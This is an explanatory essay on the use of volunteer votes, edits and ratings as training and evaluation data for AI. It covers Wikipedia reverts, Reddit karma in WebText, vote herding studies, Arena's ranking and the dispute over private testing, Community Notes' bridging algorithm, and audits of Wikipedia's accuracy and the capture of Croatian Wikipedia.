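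Revert-Risk was also more likely to flag harmless edits as damaging. In one case, an editor had removed vandalism and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the repair would be reverted, but its score would have led a patroller looking for vandalism to the wrong editor.

As expected, each model did better on the kind of label it had learned from. The five-point difference comes from a small and unrepresentative set of edits, so it does not establish that ORES is the better model in daily use. But it does show that testing on reverts instead of considered judgements can reverse which model scores better. The same could happen to a chatbot developer who treats every abandoned conversation as a sign of a bad answer, since some users leave because they got what they wanted.

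Trace data are more useful when someone has worked out what each trace means. In *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia*, Yang, Halfaker and colleagues worked with editors to define 13 intentions behind edits and trained a classifier to recognise them. It scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications. Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021) built on the same idea in *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*. They found sentences to which an editor had added a citation and used the earlier versions as examples of sentences that needed one. This conclusion is narrower and safer than "the earlier version was bad", but it still depends on the software identifying the type of edit correctly.

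### Letting paid annotators argue

Researchers have also tried discussion with crowd workers, who have no shared community and usually never meet. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) matched workers who had given different answers and let them argue by text in real time, so that each could respond to the other's reasoning over several turns. In a task that asked what a sentence says about a person and a place, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, which showed workers a general justification for the opposing answer, had raised it by 6.8 points. In a second task, based on the word-association game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

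These are large gains, and they occurred on difficult questions where the majority can easily be wrong. If two of three workers misunderstand a sentence, a vote won't correct them, but in a discussion the third may be able to point to the word they overlooked. Both tasks had known correct answers, however, so the results are good evidence about slips and misunderstandings but very little evidence about whether discussion improves a choice between two poems. The method also needs two people with opposing answers to be online at the same time, and the developer has to pay them for the time they spend waiting as well as arguing.

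In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) found that crowd workers could settle some disagreements by discussion but not others. Whether they resolved a case depended partly on how close they were to agreement at the start, and partly on how much and how well they discussed it. A discussion that fails to settle a case can still be informative, because carelessness becomes a much less likely explanation when people have explained their reasons and still disagree.

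Most developers would do well to start with separate labels, which are cheap, and to discuss only a sample of the items on which people differ. The most valuable discussions would be those that expose a fault in the guidelines, because half an hour spent on one comparison is easier to justify when it leads to a clearer rule for the next ten thousand than when it corrects a single label.

### Who wins the discussion

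A serious objection to discussion is that it rewards persistence and status. An editor who keeps replying may outlast one who has a better argument but less time. People may also give way because they are tired or want to avoid a quarrel, so the final label may suggest agreement that was never reached. One Wikibench participant worried that the "small guys" would follow the "big guys" because everyone could see who gave each label. Wikibench may add to the problem by making the first person's label the starting point for everyone else.

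On Wikipedia, a newcomer who cites the right page of a published source can win an argument about the date of a battle against an editor with 20,000 edits, at least if others are willing to check the page. In an argument about which answer is more helpful, she has no comparable source to cite, and confidence or fluency may count for more. Research on politically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors suggests that the makeup of the group also matters.

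Majority voting protects people from this pressure, but minorities fare no better under it. If one annotator in four objects to an answer because it insults her religion, the vote records only that the answer won. The others don't have to persuade her or even hear her reason, whereas in a discussion she at least has a chance to change their minds.

Wikibench keeps both individual and shared labels. The shared label records the group's decision. Editors can change only their own individual labels, so they cannot overwrite a dissenting view, though they can still persuade the dissenter to change it. One participant described people switching sides because they decided somebody else had the better argument, which is how discussion should work when the argument really is better. A developer should therefore also save the label each person makes before seeing anyone else's. Comparing these first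 labels with the final ones would show how often people change their minds and whether newcomers always move towards the veterans.

Keeping the minority's labels helps only if the developer trains the reward model on them as well as on the shared label. Even then, a single score for each answer cannot show who disagreed, so a language model trained on these scores will still learn to favour the majority's answer, including when it is talking to someone from the minority.

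## Votes and ratings from volunteers as a quality signal

Most people who judge material online vote on it without discussing it. They click an arrow on Reddit, a site where users post links and comments, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Voting takes a second, so websites collect millions of votes, and AI developers have used these votes to select training text and to compare finished models.

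A vote contains much less information than an edit. A Wikipedia editor who thinks an article has the wrong date for a battle can change 1645 to 1644, cite a book and explain the change. A Reddit user who notices the same mistake in a post can downvote the post, which lowers its score by one. Nobody can tell from the score whether she objected to the date, the author's tone or the subject. She cites no source for the next voter to check, and the wrong date stays in the post.

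### Reddit and Stack Exchange scores as training data

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select pages for WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2 and later part of the reference set for GPT-3's classifier. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they wanted pages people had already filtered, but filtering the web by hand would have been far too expensive. They therefore collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (Reddit's points). The text came from 45 million links, and slightly over eight million documents remained after deduplication and cleaning.

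Radford and colleagues took the score as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", not as a measure of accuracy, so a joke could qualify as easily as a careful history of the battle. The threshold of three was also low, since a Reddit post starts with a score of one and needs only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach it. EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, an open dataset modelled on WebText, kept the same minimum for links posted up to April 2020.

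Votes can also stand in for preference labels. On Stack Exchange, readers vote on answers, so a developer can pair two answers to the same question and record the higher-scoring one as preferred. This saves the cost of annotators, but the comparison often unfairly favors the earlier answer. An answer posted within an hour may have 12 votes before a better one appears the next day and collects four. One remedy is to keep only the pairs in which the later answer scored higher, since it overtook the other in less time. The developer should also ignore small leads, because a single reader's vote can break a tie.

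### Early votes influence later ones

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether people's votes depend on the votes they can already see. In a five-month experiment published in 2013, they randomly gave some comments on a news site similar to Reddit a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest as a control group. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

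When researchers added a false upvote to a comment, the first person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes but also prompted other people to upvote the comment, apparently to correct an unfair rating. False upvotes led to higher ratings in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

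Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that at least part of the false upvotes' effect came from people changing their opinions, and that a high rating therefore need not mean high quality. The site did not sort comments by popularity, according to *Meta*, a forum post that quotes the study, so the false upvotes did not work by moving comments up the page. They also did not seem to attract a different kind of voter.

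Reddit does sort by score, so an early vote there also affects how many people see a post. Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on 93,019 new Reddit posts, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They randomly gave each post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked its score four days later, leaving out their own vote. An upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote brought no significant average gain, but a downvote cut the final score by 37%, probably because one downvote in a long thread can push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default.

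Glenski and Weninger also found that most posts finish with a score of two or less. WebText's threshold of three was therefore just above the score of a typical post, so a single vote could decide whether a page was included. A much higher threshold would make any one vote less decisive but favour posts that had benefited from herding. Posts that received a false upvote were about 25% more likely than posts in the control group to reach a score of 2,000.

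A developer could reduce this problem by using votes that people cast before they could see the score. Tausczik and Cupani note in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* that since 2013 Reddit has let a community's moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period. That removes one influence on voters, though comments near the top of the page still have an advantage.

### Good links that nobody noticed

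Votes can also miss good material. In 2013, Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech studied popular links in r/pics, Reddit's forum for pictures, and found that about 52% had gone unnoticed the first time someone posted them. Nieman Lab reports that Gilbert began the study after students complained that links they had posted without success later did well for somebody else. The time of day may have mattered, or the later poster may have written a better title.

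Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, extended the work to every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that about 52% gained no net upvotes. This matches Gilbert's figure only by coincidence, since Gilbert measured a share of popular links rather than of all posts.

A score threshold excludes pages that nobody looked at along with pages that readers disliked. Reposting corrects some of these mistakes, because a developer can accept a link if any one post of it reaches the threshold. But people are more likely to repost things that are already well known. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, looked at YouTube videos that became popular on Reddit's video forum in 2012. Of those with more than a million views on YouTube, 41% had needed more than one post, compared with 24% of the less-viewed videos. Stoddard suspects that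 the less-viewed videos would have benefited just as much if people had reposted them as often. Someone might post the hobbyist's page about the battle to Reddit only once, at a quiet hour.

Scores are more informative for things that people do notice. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if every article were shown to the same number of people, none of whom could see the others' votes. Stoddard estimated this score from how quickly articles gained votes at different positions on the page. The method worked well on data from a music experiment in which one group saw the songs in random order and without download counts. On Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for technology links, the correlation between estimated quality and actual score ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

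This is a fairly strong relationship, but the study had to leave out articles that received too few votes. Only 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 articles that appeared on Hacker News during the study reached its main ranking. Luck affected how many votes even those articles received. Stoddard compared articles that entered the ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of being posted. Those that happened to start on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with five for those that started on the second.

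A developer can therefore take a high score as reasonable evidence that readers liked a page, but a low score is almost no evidence that they disliked it unless many people saw it. Stoddard's measure of quality also measures what readers like, so a lively account that wrongly dates the battle to 1645 could score very well.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

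A ranking by share of contests won would favour models that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain. It is the same formula that reward models use for preference labels, on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores, and Arena's software calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. It can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as other contests connect them, because the formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C.

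Small gaps in score mean little. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking for 16–22 November, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and the tenth model at 1501. By the formula, the leader would beat the tenth model in about 54 contests out of 100, ignoring ties. The report says the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

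Unlike paid annotators, Arena's voters wrote the request and know what they wanted. But people often ask a chatbot about things they do not know. Someone who asks when a battle took place is unlikely to notice a wrong date, and may vote for the answer that looks more thorough. Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters prefer answers that look impressive to answers that are correct. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its disagreement does not prove that the voters were wrong in every case.

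### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking, accused Arena of favouring large developers. They studied two million contests and 243 models and found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

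Publishing only the best result can inflate a model's score because every score includes some luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would gain 17 points without improving the model.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, as they should for identical models. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. The sharpest disagreement was over how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, states that these numbers depended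 entirely on how much variation the researchers chose for the simulation. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. In September 2026, a model with 27,189 votes had a margin of error of five points, according to IT之家. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a model with 3,000 votes would have a margin of about 15 points. If this is the usual 95% margin, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 15 points too high. That is far less than 100 points but almost the gap between first and fourth place in November's ranking. New votes after the release would gradually remove this excess.

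Luck is probably the less important issue, because a developer's 27 versions are not identical. A developer who chooses the highest-scoring version is choosing the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair answer if Arena's voters like what other users need. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. In a separate post about the paper, Willison argues that letting companies hide their lower scores encourages them to game the ranking.

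Developers can also train on the requests and votes that Arena gives them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how people would have voted. Still, the findings are consistent with a model learning the habits of one group of users without becoming much better in general.

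Volunteers provided this data for free, but it went largely to a few companies. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often make several of the best ones.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy that Arena (2026) updated in April, a developer who wants a score ready for a model's launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The score is preliminary until then, and Arena removes the model if the public version differs. This deals with the confusion over Llama 4. But Arena still lets developers test unreleased models under codenames, and says this gives the public a say in models that companies would otherwise compare in private.

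Arena is also now a business that sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin reports that its annualised revenue has reached $100 million. Many of the companies it ranks are therefore potential customers, which gives outsiders more reason to want its decisions on testing and sampling made public.

Some of Arena's newer scores do not depend on votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a measure of how reliably AI agents run computer commands, in which a language model judges whether each command failed because of the agent's mistake. Whether a command failed is a narrower question than which answer is better, and easier to check.

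### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) that was originally called Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, call this bridging-based ranking.

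The algorithm relies on matrix factorisation, a method that summarises a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. If 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", the basic model is

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The terms have the following meanings:

- μ is the general level of ratings across all raters and notes.
- i_u is the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful.
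- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is the note's own helpfulness, after the model has allowed for everything else.

The software estimates raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on their politics. It searches for the numbers that best predict the ratings, with a penalty on large numbers to keep a few ratings from producing extreme estimates. Whether a note is shown depends mainly on whether i_n is high enough.

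Suppose 100 people rate two notes on a post about the battle. Eighty of them sympathise with the side that won (f_u = 1) and 20 with the side that lost (f_u = −1). Let μ be 0.5 and i_u be 0 for everyone, and ignore the penalty. The first note accuses the losing commander of cowardice, and all 80 of the winners' sympathisers but none of the others find it helpful. The second corrects the date, and 70% of each group find it helpful.

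By a simple count, the cowardice note wins with 80% against 70%. In the model, its numbers have to satisfy

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1
0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

which gives f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0. The model attributes all of the note's support to its slant. For the date note, both predictions must equal 0.7, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.2. The date note therefore ranks higher. Another thousand votes from the winners' sympathisers would not help the cowardice note, because the model already expects them to like it.

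The same arithmetic can rank an accurate note too low. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other rate an accurate note about a massacre as helpful, its i_n is only 0.1, and it ranks below the note about the date. The method is also likely to be slow on divisive subjects, since a note needs enough raters from both groups and people go on sharing the post in the meantime.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a survey experiment that showed people posts with different notes. Notes chosen by the algorithm did better on the study's main measures than notes chosen by average rating. On Twitter, people who saw the algorithm's chosen notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. All the researchers worked for Twitter. Fewer reshares are also not evidence that the notes were accurate, since a persuasive false note could reduce resharing too.

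A developer could fit this model to preference data. An answer that insults one group's religion would count as divisive and rank below one that both groups accept, even if a majority voted for the insulting answer. To learn anyone's viewpoint, the developer would need many ratings from each annotator, and several annotators with different views for each answer. A dataset with one label for each pair of answers would not work. A developer could also train a model to write notes and reward it when they get a high i_n, but the model might simply learn to avoid anything that either group dislikes.

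### Popularity, agreement and correctness

Reddit's scores and Arena's ranking both reward popularity, but Arena measures it more carefully by hiding the models' names and showing both answers to the same person. Community Notes favors notes that different groups agree on. Such agreement is better evidence of correctness when the likely errors are partisan, because people with opposite loyalties seldom make the same partisan mistake, but it is no better when both groups are misinformed. If admirers of both armies wrongly believe that the battle took place in 1645, a note with that date can pass easily, just as an answer with that date can win on Arena.

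What people are asked to vote on may matter as much as how a website counts the votes. "Is this answer better?" leads people to judge tone, length and politics together, while "Does this page of the book give the date as 1644?" leaves far less room for taste. A developer with millions of cheap votes could use the first kind of question to find the answers that people like or argue about, then pay to have the claims in those answers checked with the second kind.

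## How accurate volunteer-curated content is, and where volunteer checking fails

In 2005 the journal Nature ran the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. Its news staff took articles on the same scientific subjects from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica's website and sent each pair to an expert, who was not told which was which. The experts returned usable reviews for 42 of the 50 pairs. They found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article compared with three. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpreting an important concept.

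### Britannica's objections and Nature's reply

Encyclopædia Britannica, in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), demanded a full retraction of Nature's comparison. It complained that some reviewers had seen only parts of its articles. One received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then criticised it for omitting material that the rest of the article covered. For another subject, Nature's staff had joined passages from two articles with text they wrote themselves. Nature had also accepted reviewers' claims of error without checking them. One reviewer wrongly objected to Britannica's spelling of the Italian town of Crotone. The company added that Nature had counted trivial and serious mistakes alike, and had called the result "close" when Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies.

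Nature (2006) refused to retract, replying that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias in a few cases to make the articles comparable in length. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims, but said that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should not have favoured either one. It also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

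Nature's reply to the charge that its reviewers made mistakes is convincing. If a third of their criticisms of each encyclopedia were wrong, the totals would fall to 108 for Wikipedia and 82 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would still have about a third more. Both encyclopedias later corrected some of the articles, so some of the criticisms were sound. The use of excerpts is a bigger problem, because cutting an article creates omissions, and this would count more against the encyclopedia with more long articles to cut. The totals combine omissions with errors, so we can't tell from them how much this mattered.

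*Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a short commentary on the data, reports that subjects with more faults in one encyclopedia's article tended to have more in the other's, with a correlation of 0.574. Either some subjects are harder to write about or some reviewers were stricter. The comparison between the two encyclopedias still holds because the same person reviewed both articles on a subject, but the figure of "four errors per article" depends partly on who the reviewers were.

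### Errors, omissions and slant in later audits

Later studies have mostly counted errors and omissions separately, and they have found many more omissions. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza et al., 2014) checked the German edition's articles on 100 drugs against facts that appeared in two standard textbooks. The articles were 99.7% accurate but contained only 83.8% of the textbook facts. Articles on 50 drugs in the English edition were similarly accurate and contained 93.1%. Six pharmacology lecturers reviewed the 224 facts missing from the German articles and considered only 84 relevant for a basic course.

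These results are good, but facts that appear in two textbooks are probably among the easier ones to get right. The German textbooks agreed on only 55% of their material, and the study did not test Wikipedia on the rest. Pharmacists who audited 20 drug articles in 2011 reported much worse results, with frequent inaccuracies as well as gaps.

Wikipedia's editors sometimes leave information out deliberately. In an earlier study that Kräenbring and colleagues describe, Wikipedia had answers to 40% of a set of questions about drugs, compared with 82.5% for a professional database, but Wikipedia's style guide has a rule against detailed dosage information. Other omissions are harder to excuse. Doctors who reviewed 35 articles on common operations found no obvious errors, but 13 of the articles left out the risks. A chatbot that relied on one of those 13 articles could mislead a patient without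 stating anything false. An omission does less harm in a pretraining corpus, because the missing fact may appear in another document.

Health is by far the best-studied subject. *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, a review of the research, found 47 studies that assessed the quality of health articles alone. Evidence from other fields is thinner and more mixed:

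- In American history, Roy Rosenzweig found only four clear errors in 25 biographies in 2006, but a study of nine history articles two years later judged Wikipedia less accurate than Britannica.
- In philosophy, articles on seven major thinkers contained no outright errors but covered only about half of what experts considered important.
- In political science, a check of thousands of articles on elections and office holders found them almost always accurate, with very frequent omissions.

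Slant is a separate problem, because an article can favour one side without stating anything false. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica. They adapted a method that scores a text by how closely its wording resembles that of Democrats or Republicans. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were further from neutral overall. The gap almost disappeared for heavily revised articles. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed.

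The method measures only how partisan an article's wording is, not its accuracy. For training data, the total amount of slanted wording may matter more than the amount per word, since a model trains on the whole article. A developer worried about slanted wording could give more weight to heavily revised articles on politics, although the study compared articles at one moment in 2012 and did not follow them through their revisions.

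### Facts that contradict each other

None of these audits covered more than a tiny part of Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) sampled the whole English edition for facts contradicted elsewhere on the site. Software split articles into single facts, searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting evidence and passed likely contradictions to people for checking. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% (1.6% to 5.0% allowing for sampling error).

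This is not an error rate, because when two articles disagree about the date of a battle, both facts count as inconsistent even though one of them may well be right. The method also misses any mistake that no other article contradicts, and the software may have overlooked some contradictions.

The same researchers built a larger collection of contradictions. More than half involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by exactly one, often in a date or year. Almost a quarter of all the contradictions were therefore differences such as 1644 versus 1645, which neither a patroller nor a quality classifier is likely to notice. Comparing articles does catch them. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with the software than with tools of their own choice. A developer could run a similar comparison across a pretraining corpus, though most web pages have fewer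 closely related pages to compare against than a Wikipedia article does.

### Why it matters how many people check, and whether they copy each other

Suppose five people each judge whether the battle took place in 1644, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five people are right. But if four of them copy the first, all five are right or wrong together. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, no more often than one person alone, even though all five agree.

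Independence also doesn't help when people know too little. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five independent people is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Larger groups do even worse.

Wikipedia's editors rarely settle a date by voting, and a single person with the right book can correct it, so a better model is the chance that at least one person notices a mistake. Suppose each editor of an article has a 1% chance of noticing and fixing a particular mistake. With five editors, the chance that somebody fixes it is about 5%. The German drug articles had an average of 143 editors each, including some bots, which raises the chance to 76%. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why an audit of popular drug articles is weak evidence about the accuracy of an article that five people have edited. The calculation also assumes that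 nobody restores the mistake.

Editors with opposing views should be less likely to share blind spots. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured the polarisation of an article's editors as the variance of these scores, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and 1 if half are at each extreme.

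Articles whose editors were more polarised had higher quality ratings in all three fields. One extra unit of variance among an article's editors multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for political articles and by about two for the other fields. One unit is a large change, equal to the difference between complete agreement and an even split between extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the statistical model used this raw scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12% for politics and 3% for the other two fields.

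The talk pages suggest how opposition might help. Polarised groups argued more, but about a narrower set of issues and in more varied words. They cited Wikipedia's policies more often, and their discussions were less abusive. However, among articles of the same length and with the same number of edits, those with more editors had lower ratings, perhaps because each person contributed less.

The main weakness is that the quality ratings came from a model that Wikimedia's researchers had built to place articles on Wikipedia's own six-step scale, and no outside expert checked the facts. A long, well-organised article with the wrong date could score highly. The measure of editors' politics was also rough. Its correlation with the party that editors named in a survey was 0.35, based on 28 people. Good articles may also attract editors from both political sides, in which case quality would cause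 the mix rather than result from it.

The study still gives developers who collect preference labels on political answers a reason to recruit annotators with different politics and have them label separately before discussing the answers.

### Popular articles that nobody improves

Volunteers choose what to work on, so their attention does not necessarily go where readers need it. In a market, producers can see from rising prices that people want more of something. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (2025) points out that peer production has no such signal.

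Warncke-Wang (2016), in *The Production and Consumption of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities*, measured the mismatch between the quality of articles and how much they are read. English Wikipedia has seven quality classes, from "stub" to "featured article". Warncke-Wang ranked articles by their page views over four weeks and worked out which class each would belong to if the most viewed articles were also the best. Only 218 of the 4,353 featured articles were among the 4,353 most viewed. Almost half of the featured articles had so few views that they would have been in the two lowest classes.

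Articles at least two quality classes below the level warranted by their popularity received 43.3% of all page views, and articles one class below received another 27.3%. "Wedding", for example, was popular enough to warrant featured status but was in the second-lowest class. Countries, religion and psychology were among the subjects whose articles were most often below the warranted level.

A perfect match is a strict standard. A good article on weddings has to cover customs all over the world, which is much harder than describing one ship. A low quality class usually means that an article is incomplete, and readers may still find accurate answers in it. But a developer who gave extra weight to featured articles would get a selection that reflects what a small number of volunteers enjoy writing about. The developer would do better to combine the quality class with a measure of what the model's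 users ask, and to look for other sources on popular subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

### Editions that hardly anyone can check

In 2020 a Reddit user noticed that much of the Scots edition of Wikipedia was not really in Scots. An American teenager who did not speak the language had written more than 20,000 articles, at least a third of the edition, largely by replacing words in English text with the help of a dictionary. The teenager had started at 12, apparently in good faith, and had become an administrator.

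All the usual controls were in place. Anyone could edit the articles, and the history showed who had written each one. But the verifiability rule is about whether a source supports a claim, and many of the claims were accurate. Only a competent reader of Scots could recognise that the language was wrong, and very few such readers were editing. The earlier 1% calculation depended on the number of editors, but here the 1% itself was close to zero for most people who saw the articles.

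Public edit histories show how many articles each account has started, so it was easy to check that one account had written a third of Scots Wikipedia. In such a case, a developer should treat the edition as largely one person's work and find out whether that person knows the language. Google's multilingual BERT, a 2018 language model, was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, including Scots. Its developers chose the languages by the size of their Wikipedia editions, and the Scots edition was large partly because of that account.

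Software can fill an edition even faster. A Swedish programmer's bot wrote most of the millions of articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, making it one of the largest by article count although few people edit it. Other small editions contain a lot of uncorrected machine translation. In 2025 Wikimedia's volunteers agreed to close the Greenlandic edition, where the main administrator had found that almost none of the text was written by Greenlandic speakers. A high number of articles per active editor is a useful warning sign for editions like these.

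Corrections to one language edition also don't carry over to the others. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) observes that the editions are written and updated independently, which leaves them with conflicting facts about the same subject. If a volunteer translates an English article that wrongly dates a battle to 1645, and an English editor corrects it the next day, the translation will keep the wrong date until someone who reads that language notices.

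A developer can leave out a doubtful English source with little loss. In a language with little text online, Wikipedia may supply much of the corpus, so a developer with a bad edition must either train on its errors or lose much of the available text. Developers also often repeat text in small languages so that the model has enough of it to learn from, which repeats any invented words too.

A developer could, with little effort, have fluent speakers read a random sample of articles before deciding how much weight to give them. If they read 100 articles and found 35 unusable, the true share would probably be within about nine percentage points of 35%. The developer could then keep articles by editors whose work had passed and drop the rest. The developer also needs to judge facts and language separately. A badly written Scots article might still have the right date, but the developer should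 not use it to teach a model Scots.

### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and used it to spread far-right accounts of history. A shortage of editors does not explain this takeover, which *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) calls capture. The paper's clearest example is the article on Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's fascist wartime regime murdered Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

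The researchers compared Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which use variants of the same language. The first three columns below come from their paper, and the fourth is the number of articles divided by the number of editors.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | about 1,200 |
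| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | about 2,100 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | about 2,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | about 11,400 |

A high number of articles per editor is a warning sign for machine-filled editions, but it would have identified the wrong edition here, because the captured edition had the fewest articles per editor. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were probably less attractive targets, since the Bosnian edition had a small audience and people tired of nationalist quarrels tended to move to the Serbo-Croatian one.

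The Serbian edition was as tempting a target for takeover as the Croatian one. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of both editions, to find out why it escaped. They attribute the difference to how each community chose its leaders and limited their power. One of Serbian Wikipedia's founders described making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. This brought in people with different politics. One editor estimated that about half were liberals and half were right-wingers, and another thought the mixture had stopped disputes from escalating.

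For a time, Croatian Wikipedia had practically only one active bureaucrat, and newcomers could advance only through personal connections. The leading administrators agreed on positions in private chats and then presented them as settled. They also appointed allies as "checkusers", who can see technical data used to detect when one person is running several accounts. According to one interviewee, a checkuser later fabricated such data to defend himself.

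Croatian Wikipedia had edit histories, talk pages, administrators and elections, like the other editions, but the group controlled the people who ran them. Plenty of people noticed mistakes, but their corrections did not last. An editor who corrected the article on Jasenovac could expect to have the change reverted, and one who complained could expect to be blocked. The group also used fake accounts to win elections for administrator. The edition had no written blocking policy, and as late as June 2021 its page on administrators described no way to remove one. Serbian Wikipedia had detailed rules on blocking users and removing administrators, and it required voters to have had an account for at least three months.

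The interviews took place after the capture, and two editions are too few to separate one cause from another. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million compared with 4.9 million. But the explanation fits what the administrators did, and the researchers cite complaints of similar abuses on the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions.

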